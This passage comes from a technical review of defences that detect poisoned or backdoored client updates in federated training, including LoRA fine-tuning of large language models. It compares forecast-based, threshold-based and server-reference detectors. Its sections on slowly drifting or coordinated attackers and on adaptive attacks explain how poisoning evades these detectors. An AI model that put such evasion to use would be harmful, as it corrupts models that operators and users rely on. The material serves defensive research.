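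The experiments used image classifiers, with 28% malicious clients and every client taking part in every round. On handwritten characters from 300 writers, the method caught all malicious clients with each of four attacks and four merging rules, but wrongly flagged between 0% and 20% of honest clients. Its highest miss rate was 36%, on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, against clients that kept their malicious changes within a normal-looking range. In a backdoor test on digits, also with plain averaging, it missed about a tenth of the malicious clients, and the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time after the server had removed the others.

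*FLDetector* also tested a version without the drift correction, which used each client's last update as the forecast. On the handwritten characters with plain averaging, this version missed 75% to 82% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 38% to 98% of honest ones. With the correction, the detector missed none of the malicious clients and wrongly flagged at most 20% of the honest ones. The correction made little difference in several other tests, including most of the backdoor tests on CIFAR-10. The handwritten-character result is still the most direct evidence that a history-based reference may need to account for the global model's movement.

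A test on digits also tracked scores over time, which the other studies mostly did not do. Malicious clients attacked for 50 rounds, then behaved honestly for 50, and repeated this cycle until round 500. Their average suspicion score rose quickly whenever an attack began and fell to about the honest level when it stopped. The gap between malicious and honest clients reappeared during each attack, with no sign of a decline like the one in LoRA-Probe's precision. However, these are average scores for one simple task, and in normal use the server would have removed the attackers at around round 60.

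Detection normally starts in round 50, because the first few dozen rounds can be unstable. LoRA-Probe takes its training data from these early rounds. An operator could use LoRA-Probe's fixed classifier first and the forecast later, much as Secure-CHG switches defences when the loss stops falling quickly.

### Clients that miss rounds

FLDetector's formula needs a client's update from the previous round, but in most federations, not every client trains in every round. If the server samples 10% of clients, only about one in ten participants also took part in the round before. The server could start from the client's last available update and correct for the model's movement since then, but this correction becomes less reliable over longer gaps because the Hessian changes as the model moves. Averaging a client's score over ten appearances would also take about 100 rounds at this sampling rate,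 and a short run might end before then.

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, deal with absences by filling the gaps. Their system, FLANDERS, arranges the local models of a round in a matrix $\Theta_t$, with one row per parameter and one column per client. For a client that the server didn't select, the column contains the current global model. A matrix autoregression, which predicts each matrix from earlier ones, then supplies the forecast. In its simplest form it is

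$$\hat{\Theta}_t = P\,\Theta_{t-1}\,Q$$

where $P$ combines parameters and $Q$ combines clients. The server treats a client as suspicious if its model is far from its column in the forecast.

Filling the gaps keeps the series complete, but if a client takes part in only 10% of rounds, 90% of its column's history is copies of the global model. The forecast then follows the global model's path well but contains little about that client. The matrix $P$ also grows quickly with the size of the model. For the 3.41 million adapter parameters in Tao and colleagues' experiments, a full $P$ would have 11.6 trillion entries, so a server could forecast only a small selection of parameters.

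Gabrielli and colleagues designed FLANDERS for federations in which attackers may outnumber honest clients. They report that it makes several merging rules more robust, and that FLDetector performs poorly with many attackers and very varied data. A client's own past can be a valid reference even if most other clients are malicious, provided that honest behaviour is more predictable than malicious behaviour.

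They tested that assumption on digits over 50 rounds, with one honest and one malicious client taking part in every round. They measured mutual information, which is high if a client's model in one round reveals a lot about its model in the next. It was higher for the honest client under all four attacks, and the differences were statistically significant. The test favoured the method because both clients started each round from a global model free of earlier attacks. It also pooled all 50 rounds, so it can't show whether the difference shrank toward the end. The malicious client trained honestly before altering its model, so the test didn't cover clients that train consistently on harmful data, which could be just as predictable as honest ones.

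An honest client's data can also change abruptly, as when a hospital adds records from a new department or a phone passes to a new user. The client's next update would then differ from its forecast and look like an anomaly, even if everyone else's updates were stable. Some LoRA methods build in abrupt changes. RoLoRA, for example, trains $B$ in one round and $A$ in the next, so a forecast would have to use the last round that trained the same matrix. FLDetector's theoretical analysis also assumes that a client sends the gradient from one ordinary training step, whereas LoRA clients usually take several steps with Adam. The forecast might still work for their updates, but the analysis does not show that it would.

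### Attackers who change slowly

A moving reference accepts gradual change by design, and an attacker can exploit this. The problem is easiest to see with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, which the detector FLTracer uses to follow clients across rounds. In a simple version with a constant gain $K$ between 0 and 1, the estimate moves part of the way toward each new observation $x_t$:

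$$\hat{x}_t = \hat{x}_{t-1} + K\,(x_t - \hat{x}_{t-1})$$

If a client's value moves by $v$ every round, the gap between the old estimate and the new observation settles at $v/K$. Suppose $K$ is 0.2 and the server flags gaps above 1. An attacker that moves by 0.19 per round never produces a gap above 0.95, but after 50 rounds it has moved by 9.5. A detector with a fixed reference and the same threshold would have flagged the attacker in round 6, but it would also have flagged an honest client that drifted by the same amount.

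The server can't distinguish these cases using only one client's history. With a lower gain, the detector catches slower attackers but adapts more slowly to honest drift, so it raises more false alarms when the global model changes quickly. FLDetector's drift correction eases this trade-off by predicting part of the honest change. But its score covers only ten rounds, so a client that has moved far from its original behaviour in small steps can still look consistent.

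*FLDetector* includes an experiment in which attackers sent updates that balanced the effect of a backdoor against the distance from the server's prediction. Detection accuracy fell as they gave more weight to evasion, but the backdoor rarely worked because the updates had become less effective. This is encouraging, but the server merged updates with the median, which gives a small minority little influence, and the experiment did not include an attack that built up gradually over hundreds of rounds.

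Comparing a client with the others protects better against a single slow attacker. Honest clients' updates usually drift together, so one that moves away from them stands out however slowly it moves. A coordinated group is harder to stop because its members also shift the median. The group can gain influence without being a majority. If some of its updates get through, they change the global model from which honest clients start the next round. The honest updates may then move as well, and the server has no record of where they would otherwise have been.

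### Comparisons within small rounds of LoRA updates

FedLNS, FLDetector and Li and colleagues' autoencoder were all tested on full models. The evidence on LoRA comes from the baselines in Tao and colleagues' Safe-FedLLM experiments, which included MultiKrum, FLAME and DnC. All three compare only clients within the same round, so they keep no data from earlier rounds. FLAME groups similar updates, keeps the majority group, limits the length of its updates and adds noise. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that lie furthest along it.

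With three malicious clients out of ten, FLAME recovered only about 2% of the drop in the pattern-matching safety score on Llama 3.1 8B, and MultiKrum and DnC recovered only about a fifth each. On Qwen2.5 7B, MultiKrum recovered 33% of the drop, FLAME 46% and DnC 54%, all more than the frozen LoRA-Probe defences did.

These results leave open whether moving references suit LoRA updates. The server drew only three clients per round. In 22 of the 120 possible draws, or 18%, at least two of the three were malicious, and a method that trusts the majority would then favour the attackers. Even two honest clients may have conversations so different that neither is a good reference for the other. The published scores also cover only the final models, so they don't show whether these methods became more or less effective during training.

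A bank would give such a small federation a broader reference. If the server stored each of the ten clients' latest change in $B$ in the bank, then once all clients had taken part, seven of the ten entries would be honest in every round. At a sampling rate of 30%, the average entry would be only 2.3 rounds old. The server could then subtract the bank's median from each new update to remove most of the drift that the clients share. Nobody appears to have tried this on LoRA updates, and it could still fail if honest clients' changes in $B$ differ too much.

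## Retraining or recalibrating the classifier during training

A server could keep a learned classifier current by retraining it during the run, but this requires labelled updates, which real clients don't supply. The server could create labels by simulating honest and malicious clients, or use the detector's own predictions as labels. It could also change only the classifier's threshold. None of the studies of LoRA updates described so far tried any of these during a federated run. Tao and colleagues suggest retraining LoRA-Probe only for a new base model. The most similar methods that have been tested come from image classification, and they refresh a reference or a test task in every round instead of a classifier.

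### Simulating labelled updates from the current model

The most direct way to get fresh labels is to repeat the simulation that produced LoRA-Probe's training data, but starting from the current global model. For a refresh every $K$ rounds, the procedure would be:

1. The server copies the current global adapter.
2. It creates simulated clients and gives each one either benign or harmful conversations from its own collection.
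3. Each simulated client trains the copy for ten steps, with the real clients' optimizer, batch size and current learning rate.
4. The server records the change in the first layer's $B$ after each step and labels it according to the client's data.
5. It fits a new probe to most of the simulated clients and tests it on the rest.
6. It uses the new probe for the next $K$ rounds and discards the simulated adapters.

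Because all simulated clients start from the real global model, the server doesn't need to merge their updates or imitate earlier rounds. The new probe's examples reflect the current $A$, the current error signals and any harmful data the model has absorbed. A refresh would also remove the need for a shared random seed, since the server works with the same adapter the clients receive.

Simulated benign updates would still differ from real ones for a reason unrelated to drift. Real clients with small datasets reuse the same examples many times during the run, while the server's examples stay new to the global model. The server could add its benign conversations to the run as the data of extra honest clients, so that the model learns them too. It can't do the same with its harmful conversations without poisoning the model, but a good defence would also keep the model from learning much from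 the attackers' data.

The simulation covers only attacks that the server's operators anticipate. Even if the server often retrains the probe on harmful conversations, the probe might not recognize a client that reverses its update.

### The cost for a hundred rounds

With $K = 10$ and an initial probe that covers the first ten rounds, the server refreshes the probe nine times, before rounds 11, 21 and so on up to 91. A refresh with 30 simulated clients, probably the number of updates Tao and colleagues used, takes 300 training steps.

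| Task | Training steps | Share of the clients' own work |
|---|---|---|
| All real clients, 100 rounds | 3,000 | 100% |
| Initial probe | 300 | 10% |
| Nine refreshes | 2,700 | 90% |

Most of the time in each refresh goes to fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a server that otherwise only averages adapters. Fitting the logistic regression adds almost none. Tao and colleagues' undefended run took 2 hours and 35 minutes. If their machine trained the clients one after another, each step took about 3 seconds. At that rate, a refresh would take about 16 minutes, and all nine would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes.

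In a real federation, the delay from refreshing the classifier could be a bigger problem than the total computation. Clients train in parallel, so a round takes only as long as ten training steps plus communication. A server with one GPU like a client's would take 30 rounds to complete a single refresh, and more refreshes would be due before it finished. Thirty GPUs would reduce this to about one round. The server could also pause the run or use fewer simulated clients, but no experiment shows how few are enough.

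### Training on the detector's own verdicts

Retraining on the detector's own predictions, a form of self-training, needs no simulation or harmful data. The server collects recent updates, labels the flagged ones malicious and the others benign, and fits a new classifier. The new classifier can learn the old one's mistakes from these labels.

An invented example with a single feature shows how this happens. Each block of rounds contains 100 updates. Of the 70 honest ones, 40 have a feature value of 0, 20 have a value of 2 and 10 have a value of 3. All 30 malicious ones have a value of 6. The detector's threshold is midway between the honest average of 1 and the malicious average of 6, so it starts at 3.5 and separates the two groups perfectly. Drift then raises every value by 1 with each new block. The table shows how many honest updates the detector flags if the server leaves the threshold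 alone, recomputes it after each block from the detector's classifications, or recomputes it from the true labels. The detector catches every malicious update in all three cases.

| Block | Fixed threshold | Own verdicts | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 70 | 30 | 10 |

In block 1, the detector wrongly flags the ten honest updates that have moved from 3 to 4. True labels would raise the threshold to 4.5, in step with the drift. But when those ten count as malicious, both averages fall, and the threshold rises only to 3.96. In block 2, that threshold wrongly flags another 20 honest updates, so the number of false alarms triples. Self-training still does better than a fixed threshold by block 4, because it follows the drift, but it never recovers from the early errors.

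The server could leave uncertain classifications out of the retraining data. If it excluded flagged updates within 1 of the threshold, false alarms in this example would stay at ten. Faster drift would defeat this rule, because wrongly flagged updates would then be further from the threshold.

LoRA-Probe's classifications would be mediocre training labels even early in a run. Across all the settings Tao and colleagues report for the client-level detector, 13% of the flagged updates came from honest clients. In a federation without attackers, every "malicious" label would be wrong, and self-training would teach the probe to flag some harmless kind of client.

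Missed attacks cause the opposite error in the labels, because malicious updates that pass the detector become training examples of honest behaviour. An attacker could use this to shift the classifier's boundary gradually.

### Resetting only the threshold

If drift moves all scores by a similar amount, the server can keep the classifier's weights and reset only the threshold, using benign data. For example, it could simulate 19 honest clients from the current global model and place the threshold just above their highest score. If real honest clients' scores follow the same distribution as the simulated ones, each has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all 19, so the expected false positive rate is 5%. Nine resets would take 1,710 training steps, about a third less than nine full refreshes. The resets would not measure how many attacks the new threshold misses.

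The server can also compute a threshold from the clients' scores without any labels. Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, do this with a system called CustodianFL. Its score is the distance between a client's model and the previous global model. If the scores in a round have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the server removes every client whose score is above

$$\mu + \lambda\sigma$$

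Han and colleagues base this on the three-sigma rule, which treats values more than three standard deviations from the mean as outliers. In their tests with ten clients, four of them malicious, $\lambda = 0.5$ worked best. A value of 3 could not have worked, because none of $n$ numbers can exceed their mean by more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ sample standard deviations, which is 2.85 for ten clients.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rule would remove about 31% of honest clients in a large attack-free round with normally distributed scores. CustodianFL avoids much of this harm by applying the rule only when an earlier check suggests an attack. The problem is worse in Tao and colleagues' rounds of three clients. Unless all three scores are equal, the highest is always at least 0.58 standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold at $\mu + 0.5\sigma$ would flag at least one client in every round. Pooling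 scores over several rounds, as a history bank does, would help but would make the threshold slower to follow drift.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, adjust the threshold within a round. Their server feeds the same test inputs to every client's model and compares how the models' outputs group those inputs. It then gives each client a local outlier factor, which is close to 1 for a client in a dense group and higher for an isolated one. They found that no single threshold suited every task, because varied data and a larger share of attackers change the outlier factors.

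The server starts with a high threshold and removes the obvious outliers. It then picks out the remaining clients whose average distance from the others is above the mean, and uses their average outlier factor as the new threshold. If three such clients have factors of 1.6, 1.4 and 1.05, the new threshold is 1.35, so the server removes the first two and keeps the third. It repeats the test until it finds no more outliers.

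Zhang and colleagues report an average F1 score of 97.6% over 30 attack configurations in image and text classification. Their method lowers the threshold only if the suspicious clients' average distance exceeds a preset limit, which protects honest clients in attack-free rounds. But that limit is fixed, so it could become outdated as the model changes.

### Choosing between a new threshold and a new classifier

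A few simulated clients with known labels would show whether the probe needs retraining or only a new threshold. The server can compare every malicious update with every benign one and count how often the old probe gives the malicious update the higher score. If it almost always does, a new threshold is enough. For example, benign scores might have risen from between −2 and 0 to between 1 and 3, and malicious scores from between 3 and 5 to between 6 and 8. A threshold of 4.5 would then separate the two groups again.

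If malicious updates no longer score higher than benign ones, moving the threshold can't help, but retraining the classifier might. The server should test the retrained classifier on simulated clients held out of training, because a probe with far more parameters than examples could fit its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. All ten snapshots from a client must stay on the same side of the split, because they come from the same data and are very similar.

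If the new probe fails this test too, retraining more often is unlikely to solve the problem. Benign and malicious updates may overlap in the chosen features, as they do at 45° in the rank-one example, where their changes in $B$ are identical. The server would then need other features, such as changes in $A$ or in a later layer, or more stable inputs from a shadow branch.

### Drift tests as triggers for retraining

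The server could avoid most of the work of retraining by doing it only when a test shows that the probe has become unreliable. The test that takes the least compute is to track the share of updates that are flagged. With 30% malicious clients, a detector that catches every attack and flags 7.5% of honest updates should flag about 35% of all updates. If its false positive rate rises to 30%, the share rises to 51%.

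Ten rounds with three clients each are too few to detect even this large change reliably. The expected number of flags rises from about 11 to 15 out of 30. If the server retrained whenever it counted 16 or more, it would detect the change only about half the time, and it would retrain in about 3% of ten-round periods with no change. These figures treat the updates as independent, which is optimistic when they come from only ten clients. The flagged share could also rise because more attackers have joined, and it could stay level if missed attacks and false alarms increased together.

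A test on the features might make the server retrain the probe unnecessarily, because the average update can turn a long way without crossing the probe's boundary. Testing the old probe on six simulated clients every ten rounds would measure its errors directly and take 540 steps over the run, a fifth as many as nine refreshes. With only six clients, though, the test could reveal a collapse but not a modest decline.

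CustodianFL activates its outlier rule with a tested trigger, although the trigger starts an inspection, not retraining. It compares each client's model with the previous global model and with the client's own earlier model, and raises an alarm if either cosine similarity is below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, it was correct at least 93% of the time in Han and colleagues' tests, which included attacks that replaced a model's weights with random numbers or zeros. A client that trains normally on harmful data would rarely trigger the alarm, because its model would have to turn by more than 60° for the cosine to fall below 0.5.

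### A server update from clean data

FLTrust, by Cao and colleagues, weights clients by how similar their updates are to one the server computes. The server recomputes its update every round, which avoids outdated training data. The method needs no harmful examples or classifier. In Tao and colleagues' federation, simulating one client per round would take 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,700 for refreshing the probe nine times.

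In most of Cao and colleagues' tests, 20 of 100 clients were malicious, all clients took part in every round, and the server had 100 clean examples. On CIFAR-10, after 1,500 rounds, the final model trained with FLTrust had an error rate of 18% without an attack and at most 20% under any of the five attacks. Plain averaging had an error rate of 16% without an attack and 90% under the strongest attacks. Cao and colleagues designed one of the five, an adaptive attack, to defeat FLTrust.

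Cao and colleagues also tested less representative clean data by drawing larger shares of the server's examples from a single class. The table shows the final error rates on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images in ten classes.

| Share of server data from one class | No attack | Attack designed against Krum | Attack designed against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 11% | 12% | 14% |
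| 40% | 12% | 16% | 16% |
| 60% | 15% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 16% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

FLTrust tolerates moderate bias, but at 60% bias the model works almost normally until it is attacked, and then fails completely. An operator who tested the system only with honest clients could easily miss this failure. The right mix of data is hard to choose when conversations are private, because the operator can't see which languages, topics and styles the clients' data contain.

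Updates from harmful conversations may also point partly in the same direction as updates from benign ones, because both kinds of conversation teach the model to answer in a conversational style. If honest clients' updates had a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the server's update and malicious clients' updates had 0.2, malicious clients would still have 22% of the influence when they made up 30% of all clients.

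Cao and colleagues report the final models' errors, not detection rates by round, so their results don't show whether the trust scores became less accurate during training. In Che and colleagues' Secure-CHG experiments, FLTrust did slightly worse than no defence in the last 30 of 50 rounds. So a reference can be poor late in a run even if it is current. One possible reason is that the global model fits the server's few examples so well that the server's update becomes mostly noise.

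### A new test task in every round

Li and Dai's *BackdoorIndicator* renews the test before each round instead of renewing the reference. The server trains the global model on a few hundred images unrelated to the clients' task, each with a randomly chosen label from that task. If the model classifies animals and vehicles, the server might label pictures of flowers "truck" or "frog". Honest training quickly erases these associations, but backdoor training tends to preserve those with the attacker's target label, because it also teaches the model to give that label to unusual images.

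When the clients return their models, the server measures each model's accuracy on the planted images separately for each label. It rejects a client if accuracy on any label exceeds a threshold, which was 95% in the CIFAR-10 tests. The threshold never changes, but the planted task is new to the clients in every round, so the test doesn't depend on examples from early in the run.

Li and Dai tested attacks that began in round 400, 800 or 1,200 and lasted 250 rounds. There were 100 clients with very different data, and each round included one attacker and nine honest clients. These are the averages over 16 combinations of backdoor and training method on CIFAR-10:

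| Attack begins in round | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 64% | 29% |
| 800 | 74% | 23% |
| 1,200 | 80% | 21% |

The detector performed better later in training, unlike LoRA-Probe's. It raised fewer false alarms, which Li and Dai attribute to honest updates becoming smaller and more alike. It missed many attacks but kept the backdoor's success rate at or below 34% in all 48 tests, while the rate exceeded 90% in some undefended models.

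However, the verdicts would be poor labels for retraining another classifier. Even in the latest period, the server flagged almost two honest clients per round, so only about 30% of flagged updates were malicious.

BackdoorIndicator largely avoids the objection to FLTrust, because its server data are supposed to differ from the clients' data. Its accuracy still depends on which images the server uses. In repeated tests with one type of backdoor, the detector caught 96% of malicious updates and flagged 22% of honest ones when the server used photographs from CIFAR-100. With random noise, it caught 90% and flagged 41%. An attacker who knows the method could also train on honest data first to erase the planted task, then add the backdoor.

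This approach may not work for federated fine-tuning of language models. The server could plant arbitrary answers to nonsense prompts in the adapter, but the clients in Tao and colleagues' experiments train for only ten small steps, which may be too few for honest clients to erase those answers. In that case, the server would flag every client. Harmful conversations also have no single target label, so training on them might erase the planted answers as quickly as honest training does. An operator could check both points with little effort by planting such answers once and comparing how many survive in simulated honest and malicious clients.
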